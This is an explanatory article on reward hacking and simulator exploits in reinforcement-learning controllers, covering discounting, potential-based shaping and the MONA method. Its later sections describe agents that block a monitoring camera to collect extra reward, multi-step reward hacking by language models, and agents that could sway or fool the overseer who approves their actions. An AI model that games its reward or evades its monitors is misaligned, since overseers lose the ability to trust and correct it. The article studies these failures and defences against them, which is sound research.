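# Reward exploitation and physically implausible behaviour in controllers trained by reinforcement learning

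## How a controller is trained on cumulative reward, and two ways it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A training program runs the controller on a machine, usually a simulated one, scores what happens with a number called the reward, and adjusts the controller to make the total reward as large as possible. Researchers have trained walking robots, game players and regulators of fluid flow this way. The method is convenient because the designer can score the task without specifying how to do it. However, a controller can reach a high total through behaviour that the designer did not want, or through motion that no real machine could perform.

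A common explanation for bad behaviour in trained controllers fails to distinguish several things that designers choose separately. According to this explanation, the problem is that rewards are added up over time, which lets a good score at one moment make up for bad behaviour at another, so a reward computed at every time step should be safer. This argument is hard to judge until the design choices are considered separately.

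### A robot told to move forward

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) describes training a simulated humanoid robot with 10 powered joints to move forward. The robot's *state* is its full physical condition at one moment, represented here by 33 numbers. The controller is called a *policy*. It is a learned rule, now usually a neural network, that maps the state, or an *observation* that covers only part of it, to an *action*, which here is a command to the joints. The simulator then computes the state 0.01 s later, the program computes a reward, and the cycle repeats. An *episode* lasts 2,000 steps (20 s) unless the robot reaches a terminal state, such as a fall, before then. The whole sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*.

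The reward for the two-legged walker at each step was

$$r = v_{\text{fwd}} - 10^{-5}\|u\|^2 - 10^{-5}\|f_{\text{impact}}\|^2 + 0.2$$

where $v_{\text{fwd}}$ is forward speed, $u$ the action and $f_{\text{impact}}$ the force of impacts. Training does not maximise this number by itself. It maximises the *return*, the discounted sum of the present reward and all later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

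The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by $\gamma$ once for each step it lies in the future. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value, and a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1%.

Vignon, Rabault and Vinuesa (2023), in *Recent advances in applying deep reinforcement learning for flow control*, note that in such a sum higher rewards at other times can make up for a low one. Walking depends on this property, although it is presented as a flaw in the common explanation. A robot may earn little reward while it shifts its weight before a step, but the shift is worthwhile because the sum also includes the rewards that follow.

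The constant 0.2 in the reward is the same for every action at a given step, but because rewards are summed over the episode, it favours policies that make the episode last longer. Without it, the penalties for effort and impact might outweigh the gains. Every further step would then lower the total, and the best policy would be to end the episode as fast as possible. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that walkers fell forward when the bonus for staying up was too small and stood still when it was too large.

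### What the word "cumulative" leaves open

The program can compute a reward at every step, as above, or give the whole episode a single score when it ends. A controller rewarded at every step can still be trained on cumulative reward, although people often describe the two as opposites. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) trains a simulated humanoid in a typical modern way. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of several terms, and the training objective is the discounted sum of those rewards over time.

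Designers seldom rely on an episode-level score alone, because it gives the training program too little information to learn from. In the computer game NetHack, the real goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, reports that this happens too rarely for rewarding it alone to provide a usable signal. Researchers therefore used the game score, which also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold. Many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition then stayed in the upper levels and killed monsters, because they could score well without pursuing the amulet. Rewarding a controller at every step can therefore create an exploit as well as prevent one.

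A trajectory score can also be used outside the policy's training, to choose the reward the policy trains on. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) trains policies for simulated muscle-driven bodies on a single-step reward. An outer search looks for the single-step reward whose policy does best when its full motion is judged against a goal such as "walk forward".

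The *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward can influence the training of the present action. It is a separate choice, set by the discount factor $\gamma$. "Per-step" contrasts with "cumulative" only when $\gamma = 0$, because the return then includes only the present step's reward.

Designers also choose the region over which they measure the reward. This choice matters when many actuators work on one extended system, but it hardly arises for a walking robot, which has one body and one forward speed. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (Holme, Rabault and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rotating detonation engine, in which one or more detonation waves travel round a ring-shaped chamber. In most of its designs, 16 segments of the ring had separately adjustable fuel-injection pressure. Where the segments acted as separate agents, they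 all received one global reward, computed from the wave pattern of the whole ring. A local reward would have scored each segment on the waves next to it. "Local" and "global" refer only to space here, and either kind of reward can be computed at each step, as this one was, and summed over thousands of steps.

### The horizon in seconds

A discount factor does not say how far ahead training looks until one knows the length of a time step. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the usual rule of thumb takes that number as the effective horizon in steps. Multiplying by the time step $\Delta t$ gives it in physical time:

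$$T \approx \frac{\Delta t}{1-\gamma}$$

Bora's humanoid makes 50 decisions a second, a step of 0.02 s, with $\gamma = 0.99$, so its horizon is about 2 s. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.998 would extend the horizon to 10 s. At $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards beyond the horizon still carry a bit over a third of the total weight. Training can use stretches shorter than the horizon. In Bora's set-up, the training program collects only 24 steps at a time, under half a second, and a second network (the *critic*) estimates the return from there on. How well training accounts for the later part of the horizon depends on how good that estimate is.

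Holme and colleagues compared controllers that act at different intervals $\Delta t$, from 0.25 to 8 of the simulation's time units (one unit is about 49 microseconds in a laboratory-sized engine). A fixed $\gamma$ would have given controllers that act rarely a much longer horizon in physical time than those that act often. They instead chose a horizon $T_h$ and set $\gamma = 1 - \Delta t/T_h$, which trained better than a fixed $\gamma$. For the segmented controllers, $T_h$ was 10 units, about the time that fuel takes to build up again behind a wave. They used 100 units for a simpler controller with one pressure for the whole ring, because it acts more slowly on the waves.

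| Controller | Time step | γ | Horizon in steps | Horizon in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, Bora | 0.02 s | 0.99 | 100 | 2 s |
| Same time step, higher γ | 0.02 s | 0.998 | 500 | 10 s |
| Engine with 16 segments, shortest interval, Holme and colleagues | 0.25 units | 0.975 | 40 | 10 units |
| Engine with 16 segments, longest interval | 8 units | 0.2 | 1.25 | 10 units |
| Engine with one pressure | 10 units | 0.9 | 10 | 100 units |

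The engine with $\gamma = 0.9$ has a horizon ten times as long as the one with $\gamma = 0.975$. In the row with $\gamma = 0.2$, the discount factor alone implies a horizon that barely extends past the present step. But each step there lasts 8 time units, and Holme and colleagues compute the stability part of the reward over the whole interval, so much of the summing over time happens in the reward instead of the return. The best segmented design still reached its target in at least 73% of trials, on average, at every interval tested, including this one.

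A long horizon makes it harder for the training program to determine which actions led to a good outcome, because the candidates may number 40 rather than one or two. This is the *credit assignment* problem, and it gives designers a reason to keep horizons short that is unrelated to exploitation.

### An error in the reward, an error in the dynamics

The reward that a designer codes is a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the *true objective*, the result that the designer wanted. *Reward exploitation*, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, is behaviour that scores high on the proxy reward and badly on the true objective. A real machine could behave this way.

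The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues retell how the trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

Holme and colleagues found the same problem with a reward calculated entirely per step. An early version measured the stability of the waves only near the end of each action interval, and some policies produced patterns that looked regular at those instants but were irregular in between. Others settled into a flat, high-pressure state with no detonation waves, which scored well on steadiness and symmetry because nothing moved. The researchers responded by measuring stability over the full interval, penalising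 flat solutions and adding a separate reward for the right number of waves. They changed what each reward measured but still summed the rewards over time, which is some evidence that the summing did not cause the problem here.

Unwanted behaviour alone does not prove that the reward is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool built around a small grid with pits, demonstrates this by rewarding the agent for falling into a pit. With a reward of 20, the computed optimal policy is to head for the nearest pit, and the agent learned to do so in all 10 training runs. With a reward of 5, the trained agent also headed for the pit, but the optimal policy avoids it, so the fault lay in insufficient training. *Q-Learning Lab* acknowledges that this was first mistaken for reward hacking. Nobody can compute the optimal policy for a humanoid robot, but a cruder check is to compare the returns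 of the unwanted and wanted behaviours. If the unwanted behaviour earns more, as in CoastRunners, there is reason to suspect the reward.

A controller can also exploit errors in the simulated dynamics. Suppose the reward for moving forward is perfect, but the simulator miscalculates the contact between foot and floor, so that a certain rapid shuffle produces a forward push that real physics would not. The simulated robot does move forward, but no real robot could move that way. This is a *simulator exploit*, and changing the reward does not correct the faulty physics. When a learned network predicts the motion in place of a hand-written simulator, this is usually called *model exploitation*.

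One system can have both errors. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy shields. Some enemy shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again. After the researchers patched this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

Some motions are allowed by the laws of physics but are beyond what actuators or bodies can deliver or sustain. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) state that the body's joints, grippers and support contacts must be able to carry out the action. The most successful detonation controllers fail this requirement. Their injection pattern travels round the ring with the waves, and fixed injectors would have to switch at about 45 kHz to produce even a simple pattern of this kind, far faster than valves can. Holme and colleagues acknowledge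 this and present the result as proof that the waves are controllable in principle. Bora's humanoid had a similar problem. With no reward term for the waist, the joint turned to its 45° limit and stayed there at every step, yet the policy earned more reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%). A simulated joint can stay at its limit indefinitely, but a real one would probably wear or overheat, and nothing in the logged numbers indicated the problem.

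A designer can address this intermediate kind by simulating the actuator's limits or by penalising actuator use in the reward. The penalty has to be large enough to affect what the controller learns. In the walker's reward above, an action vector of length 100 would reduce the reward by 0.1, which an extra 0.1 m/s of speed would offset.

Conversely, a reward can require an impossible motion in a simulator that is correct. Bora rewarded the humanoid for copying a leg lift in which the centre of mass lay 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot, a pose that no robot could hold. Seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration failed to produce the lift, and the policy kept both feet on the ground.

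### Why training finds the errors

A controller can exploit its reward without any intent to cheat. The score used in training can be written as $\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)$, where $J$ is the true worth of policy $\pi$ and $e$ is the error from a faulty reward or simulator. Training raises $\hat{J}$, which it can do by raising either $J$ or $e$, so the policy that scores highest tends to have a large error in its favour. Errors that lower the score do less visible harm, because training steers away from the behaviour they underrate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) bases its definition of reward hacking on overrated combinations of state and action. Such a combination does damage only if the policy can reach it, but training searches for combinations that score highly.

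A learned simulator's average accuracy gives little protection against this kind of search. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested learned simulators that accurately predicted unseen recordings of a four-legged robot, none of which contained falls. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes generated by those simulators, but in all 80 episodes run in physics.

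The error need not be large either. When Bora's humanoid received the command to stand still, the speed-tracking part of its reward was $\exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$, which is highest at zero speed but nearly flat around it. At small speeds the lost reward grows with the square of $v$, so any advantage proportional to $v$ outweighs it. Leaning into a slow forward creep made balancing a little easier, and the robot did this on every command to stand. At 0.2 m/s it still collected 0.85 of the maximum of 1. Adding a penalty proportional to speed cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

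The horizon affects errors in the reward and errors in the dynamics model differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines both as a pair of policies that the faulty version and the true version rank in opposite order. At $\gamma = 0$, a faulty reward can still reverse a ranking, but a faulty dynamics model cannot, because the return no longer includes what happens after the action. The flat, waveless state in the detonation engine scored well at each individual step, so a shorter horizon would not have removed the incentive to reach it. Bora's creeping robot may be different, since creeping presumably increased later reward by making balance easier.

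The same paper proves a bound for errors in the dynamics. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the next-state probabilities in the model and in reality, and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. If $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem rules out reversals in which one policy is better in the model and the other is better in reality, each by more than about 8% of the largest possible return. This threshold rises to 50% at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 83% at $\gamma = 0.998$, where the bound guarantees very little. The proof covers only systems with finitely many states and actions. Because $\delta$ is a worst case, a simulator that is right everywhere except for one impossible foot contact can have $\delta = 1$, and the bound is then useful only for planning little more than a single step ahead.

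## A simulated bicycle that rides in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an early example of reward exploitation in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained a controller first to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. They rewarded the controller for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in a loop.

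### Learning to balance

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing task. At each time step the learning program, or *agent*, received the bicycle's lean, its first and second derivatives, and the handlebars' angle and turning speed. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight to one side. The only reward was a punishment for falling over. Training stopped once the agent could balance for 1,000 s, which took about 500 falls on average. One agent rode no further than 7 m in any of its first 151 rides, but some time later it covered 30 to 40 m at a time.

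A fall follows a series of steering movements, so it is hard to work out how much each one contributed, a problem called credit assignment. To handle this, the agent estimated the expected return from each action in each state, called the action's *Q-value*. It also kept a fading record of its recent choices, so that a fall changed the values of the latest actions most. Randløv gives about 35 time steps as a typical half-life for such a record.

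### Why eleven laps beat arriving

Riding to a goal is harder, because the agent has to balance and navigate at once. A reward for arrival alone would come too rarely for the agent to learn from. Designers often use *reward shaping*, adding rewards that guide the agent towards the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal, with no matching penalty for heading away.

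A simplified example shows how circling can earn more than reaching the goal. Suppose the reward is 1 point per metre of approach, with no penalty for moving away and no discounting, and the goal is 100 m away. Riding straight there earns 100 points. On a circle 10 m across, the bicycle gets 10 m closer to the goal on one part of each lap and 10 m further away on the rest, so each lap earns 10 points and the total passes 100 on the eleventh lap. A bonus for arriving only delays the point at which circling earns more, to lap 111 if the bonus is 1,000 points.

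Circling also fits the way a bicycle balances. Physics Today explains that a cyclist stays up by steering in the direction of the lean, which puts the bicycle on a curve. At 4 m/s, a bicycle leaning 0.1 radians (about 6°) balances on a circle of 16 m radius. A real bicycle could ride such a circle, so the controller exploited the reward without needing an error in the simulator.

Course slides from Brown University (2024) give a different account, in which the extra reward is for balancing and the agent may circle because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That would be a different fault, because a reward for staying upright accumulates on any route, like the survival bonuses given to simulated walkers, and favours circling only because arriving ends the episode.

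Summing rewards over time contributes to the problem. The bicycle receives no reward while it rides away from the goal, and only the later approach makes that part of the lap worthwhile. With $\gamma = 0$, riding away would never be worthwhile, but the agent also could not learn to balance, because the punishment for a fall comes many steps after the steering that caused it.

A moderately short horizon does not remove the loop. With a horizon of 25 s (100 m of riding at 4 m/s) and no bonus for arriving, riding straight to the goal from 100 m away is worth about 63 points after discounting. Circling on the spot is worth about 34, so the bicycle earns more by setting off. Once it is 15 m away, finishing is worth only about 14 points, while circling between 15 m and 5 m from the goal is still worth about 34, so the bicycle would ride most of the way and then circle.

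### Shaping with a potential

The direct repair is to charge as much for moving away as the reward pays for approaching. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in a general form. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that expresses how promising the state is. For the bicycle this could be minus the distance to the goal. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns, on top of the base reward,

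$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, moving from 60 m to 59 m from the goal earns $-59 + 60 = 1$ point, and moving back loses 1 point.

To see what this does to the return, add up the shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, each discounted as usual:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})]$$

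The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. The sum therefore collapses, or *telescopes*, to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

A bicycle that rides in a closed loop ends where it began, so $s_T = s_0$, and with $\gamma = 1$ the total is zero. The bicycle now earns nothing for eleven laps, but still earns $0 - (-100) = 100$ points for riding to the goal.

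The optimal policy stays the same because the shaping total does not depend on what the controller does. If the episode ends in a state whose potential is zero, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ disappears. It also shrinks to nothing if the episode never ends, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In either case, the return with shaping, $G'$, differs from the original return $G$ only by a constant that the starting state fixes:

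$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

This holds for every trajectory, so it also holds for the average over chance events. Subtracting the same number from every policy's return cannot change which policy is best. Shaping likewise lowers the Q-value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the best action remains the best.

With discounting, a bicycle that rides in circles can still collect shaping reward, but this gives it no advantage over riding to the goal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a bicycle that always stays 100 m from the goal receives $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$ point at every step. The discounted sum of those points over an endless episode is 100, the same amount that shaping adds to a ride to the goal from that distance.

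Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, though not necessarily in every task. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards of these other kinds.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that every terminal state must have potential zero, a condition it credits to Grześ (2017). For the bicycle, terminal states include falls. Suppose that a fall costs 1 point, that arriving has no reward of its own, and that the designer leaves the potential at minus the distance when the bicycle falls. A rider who falls 5 m short of the goal then collects 95 points of shaping and loses 1. A rider who circles safely until time runs out collects nothing, although the base reward ranks safe circling higher. If the potential is set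 to zero at every ending, both riders receive 100 points of shaping, and safe circling scores 1 point higher because it avoids the penalty for falling. The fall itself then earns 5 points of shaping, which a designer might mistake for a bug.

### What the learner finds

The theorem concerns the optimal policy, and training may not find it. For several algorithms that learn Q-values, Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial Q-values include the potential. The potential therefore works as a first guess about which states are good. Experience can correct a bad guess, but this may take longer than the designer is willing to train.

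The ideal guess is the best return achievable from each state. With that as the potential, the base and shaping rewards together average zero for an optimal action and less than zero for any other, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A single-step reward can thus contain information about the distant future. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) try to approximate this ideal. They use recorded data to learn an upper bound on the best achievable return, then use that bound as the potential. Their method is designed for data that unobserved factors may have distorted, and they report strong results on common simulated control tasks.

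A poor potential can harm learning. *RECREG* (2026), which develops a method for keeping agents within safety rules, tested shaping in a small grid world. Automatically generated potentials made learning slightly unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. With a different learning algorithm, the same kind of shaping made the agent collapse to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. Another shaping scheme, based on cycles, improved both safety and task performance for that algorithm. These results are consistent with the theorem, because a policy can remain optimal without the agent learning it.

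Much of the evidence in favour of the method also comes from grid worlds. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) notes that most studies of whether potentials speed up learning had used grid worlds or other low-dimensional systems, while robotics relied mainly on ordinary shaping. More recent work uses potentials for complex bodies and camera images, though it does not always meet the theorem's conditions. *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026) trains a simulated infant to roll over. The reward is 500 for success and otherwise 100 times the change in a progress score, minus a penalty for effort. Without discounting, rocking back and forth earns nothing from the progress term, for the same reason that the bicycle's laps earn nothing. But the published formula leaves out the factor $\gamma$.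 If training uses $\gamma = 0.99$, this omission adds a small reward at each step for being partway through the roll. The discounted total of these additions stays below 100, so it is unlikely to outweigh the reward for success. The effort penalty is not a difference of potentials either, and it can change which policy is optimal.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026) adds potential-based shaping to a simple reward for success in eight robot tasks. The potential is the score that a learned network gives each camera image. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee does not apply, because an image shows only part of the state. The intermediate scores would still cancel, as long as the program adds and later subtracts the same score for each image.

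Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the guarantee still holds for potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this result to keep improving its potential as training goes on. *Reward-Zero* (2026), however, warns that many learned rewards change over time in ways that break the theorem's assumptions and can bias the policy. These positions are compatible because the terms cancel if the value subtracted at one step is the same value added at the step before. If the network changes in between and the program recomputes only one of the two, the agent may be able to exploit the remainder.

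Designers can also avoid the problem by adding fewer terms to the reward. In tasks where a machine has to hold a position, they usually penalise velocity as well as distance from the target. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) finds that classical trajectory optimisation needs the velocity penalty but a common family of reinforcement learning methods does not. It also finds that the penalty often makes learning brittle. In other tasks the designer wants a reward that continues indefinitely. *CycleRL* (2026), a recent bicycle controller, earns a constant reward for every step it stays up, plus rewards for matching a commanded speed and heading. None of these rewards is a difference of potentials, but the task has no destination, so the bicycle loses nothing by continuing to ride. If the commanded heading is fixed, a bicycle that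 circles loses heading reward on most of each lap.

### When the base reward is wrong

Shaping would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling in the lagoon instead of finishing the race. The researchers trained it on the game score, which does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that they had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

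In the bicycle task, the loop came from a reward that the designers had added, so they could fix it without changing the base reward. In CoastRunners, the lagoon loop earned more base reward than finishing the race. Because $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$, any potential would have changed both returns by the same amount and left the gap between them unchanged.

A designer would first have to replace the game score with a reward for finishing. Progress along the course could then serve as the potential, and the boat would earn nothing overall by circling in the lagoon. In a race of several laps, the potential would also have to count completed laps. Otherwise, each time the boat crossed the starting line, it would lose the reward it had earned for progress on that lap.

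OpenAI's proposed remedies also change what the agent learns to pursue. The agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate whole episodes, and OpenAI suggested that very little such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. The agent could also infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but OpenAI warned that such a reward might transfer badly. An agent used to games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as harmless where the stakes are higher. Adding an overseer's approval of each action to the reward is shaping in the broad sense, but the added term is not generally a difference of potentials, so it can change which policy is optimal.

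## A grid world in which the optimisation horizon is varied

Potential-based shaping cannot repair a faulty base reward, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Another approach is to keep the faulty reward and shorten the horizon over which training adds it up. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, where they could lengthen the optimisation horizon one step at a time without changing the coded reward.

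### Two boxes and a camera

An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row faces the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. A box in the bottom row blocks the camera's view of the hole, so the agent can push in the other box without ending the episode and then push in the blocking box as well. Each episode lasts at most 50 steps.

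If the intended plan takes $n$ steps and the unwanted plan takes $m$, their returns are

$$1 - 0.01n \quad\text{and}\quad 2 - 0.01m$$

The unwanted plan earns more unless it takes at least 100 extra steps. Since an episode lasts at most 50, it earns more whenever there is time to carry it out. Here is one possible starting position, with A for the agent, 1 and 2 for the boxes and O for the hole:

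```
.  .  .  .
.  .  2  .
.  1  A  .
O  .  .  .   <- camera
```

If the agent moves one cell at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, it can push box 1 left, walk round above it and push it down into the hole. This takes four moves and returns 0.96. It can also get both boxes in by pushing box 2 across to the left-hand column, pushing box 1 down into the bottom row to hide the hole, pushing box 2 down the column into the hole, and walking round to push in box 1. This takes 14 moves and returns 1.86.

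A designer who knew about the trick could patch the reward. From this position, any penalty above 0.1 per step would make the intended plan the better one. Farquhar and colleagues are interested in exploits that nobody has noticed and so nobody can patch yet.

### One step of reward, plus approval

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) has two parts. The first is to train each action only on the reward that immediately follows it, which is the same as setting $\gamma = 0$. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, and the later reward for the second box no longer reinforces it. But walking towards a box earns no immediate reward either, so the change also removes the incentive to do that.

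The second part supplies the missing foresight. An overseer, who could be a person, a hand-written formula or another model, scores how useful each action looks for the rest of the task. The agent then picks the action with the highest total:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary instantaneous reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The overseer has to judge the action without observing its consequences. To train a neural network this way, the program cuts each recorded trajectory into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward, and runs a standard learning algorithm on the result.

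In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer. They computed the best policy for the true objective, which is +1 for the first box and −1 for any further one. The approval for an action was the expected return from following this policy afterwards. In the position above, pushing box 1 leaves three more moves, so its approval is 0.97. The unwanted plan starts with a step to the right, after which the intended plan would need five moves, so the approval for that step is 0.95 and the agent pushes the box instead.

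Approval is a form of reward shaping. Unlike shaping with a potential, it can outweigh the coded reward, because with a horizon of one step no later term cancels it. The overseer's judgement therefore matters much more than the designer's choice of potential did for the bicycle.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the best return still achievable, the one-step agent does as well as one trained over the full horizon. They also prove that if the approval comes from an expert's expected return, the agent does at least as well as the expert, so the method can improve on imitation. Both results measure performance by the coded reward, even where that reward is faulty. So an overseer who estimated the best achievable coded return in Camera Dropbox would approve of blocking the camera.

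There is also an intermediate version, *M-step myopia*, which counts several steps of reward and then relies on approval for what lies beyond them:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r^I_t + \gamma\, r^I_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^M r^I_{t+M} + r^A_{t+M+1} \,\right]$$

$r^I_t$ and $r^A_t$ are the reward and the approval at step $t$. Unlike a discount factor alone, this formula can give nearby rewards high weight and still exclude every reward past the limit. The sum as written contains $M+1$ rewards. In the grid-world experiments, Farquhar and colleagues count the horizon so that 1 means MONA and 50 means ordinary training.

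### What the agent does at each horizon

The experiment used value iteration at horizons from 1 to 50. This method computes the best action for every state exactly, so an agent's good behaviour cannot be the result of insufficient training. The experiment also varied the quality of the approval by adding random noise to it.

| Approval | Short horizon | Longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Intended behaviour, even at one step | Blocks the camera more and more often |
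| Very noisy | Often fails the task | Intended behaviour at a well-chosen horizon, then exploitation |
| None | Fails the task | Intended behaviour, then exploitation |

The starting position above shows where these ranges come from. Without approval, an agent with a horizon of fewer than 4 steps cannot reach any reward. With a horizon of 4 to 13 steps, it can reach one reward, and the intended plan is the quickest way to get it. From 14 steps on, it can get the reward for both boxes, so the exploit earns more than the intended plan. Other starting positions have different thresholds, so the same horizon can produce failure from one position and exploitation from another.

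The safe range should therefore be wider when the exploit takes much longer than the task. In a variant of the experiment that supports this, Farquhar and colleagues used four partly transparent boxes, so that hiding the hole took one, two or three of them. They could allow a longer horizon before exploitation appeared when hiding the hole took more boxes. Enlarging the grid lengthened both the task and the exploit but did not change the overall pattern. In practice a designer does not know how long the shortest exploit is, so these results give a reason to choose a cautious horizon but no way to calculate one.

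Noise is so harmful at short horizons because good and bad moves receive similar approval. In the example, their approvals differ by 0.02, while the noise in one test had a standard deviation of 0.9. A longer horizon helps because it brings in the real reward of 1, which is comparable in size to that noise. An agent with no approval avoided exploitation better than one with very noisy approval, presumably because noise sometimes gives high scores to states on the way to the second box.

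The result also held for neural networks trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Over 10 trials of each method, ordinary PPO converged on blocking the camera and MONA on pushing in a single box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the DeepMind team's released data. Ordinary PPO exploited the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA behaved as intended in 99.9% and never exploited the reward.

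Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had succeeded only because the approval steered the agent away from ever trying the exploit. They started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. With MONA, the agent unlearned the exploit in about the time it needed to learn the task from scratch. The test had only three runs, but it is good evidence that the change in incentives matters and that the method does not depend on lucky exploration.

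Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models on two-step coding and loan-approval tasks. Ordinary training again produced exploits that spanned both steps, but MONA did not.

### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues define *multi-step* exploitation as an unwanted strategy with a high return that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Blocking the camera and pushing in the second box together fit this definition. In *single-step* exploitation, one unwanted action alone earns a high reward.

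Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the first kind. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the state that the action produces and the reward and approval for that action, but not any later state or reward. An agent trained over the full horizon has an incentive to control later states and rewards as well. The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that its objective counts. Under MONA, an action still affects later rewards, but the objective for that action does not count them.

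The theorem describes the training objective, so a trained policy may still exploit the reward. An agent could carry out the first half of an exploit because it looks useful for some other reason, which would leave it a short step from the second half. In Camera Dropbox, for example, an agent might hide the hole by accident and end up ready to push in the second box. The coded reward for that push is 1, so even a one-step agent has a reason to make it unless the approval counts heavily against it.

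A longer horizon does not always lead to a higher return or more exploitation. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which a one-step agent happens to take the best path and scores 91, while a two-step agent takes another path and scores −91. They present adjusting the horizon as a useful way to trade off safety against performance, but say that they cannot guarantee this in general.

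Shortening the optimisation horizon does not prevent exploits that take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these are usually easier to notice and patch, because a single step gives the agent less room to reach situations the overseer does not understand. This practical argument becomes weaker as the step gets longer.

The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for its current action. If the overseer is a person, an action that only looks promising receives as much approval as one that is promising.

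Finally, the agent may perform worse, because it can only learn long-term strategies that make sense to the overseer and will miss good ones that nobody understands yet. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" in the Go program AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. In an interview by Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the main contributors to *MONA*, argues that the method could still go well beyond human ability, because people can recognise a good plan that they could not have invented. Filan suggests training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it surpasses the amateur, which would directly measure the loss in performance. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring for exploits and patching them is enough.

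### Where the approval comes from

Richard Ngo objected to this family of methods in 2020, before MONA existed. To give useful approval, an overseer has to imagine an action's outcome. If the real outcome would fool the overseer, the imagined one may be just as misleading, and approval will then reward the first step of the bad plan. Filan retells Ngo's example of an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, foresees a book that will sell well, and approves, without realising the finished book will be propaganda.

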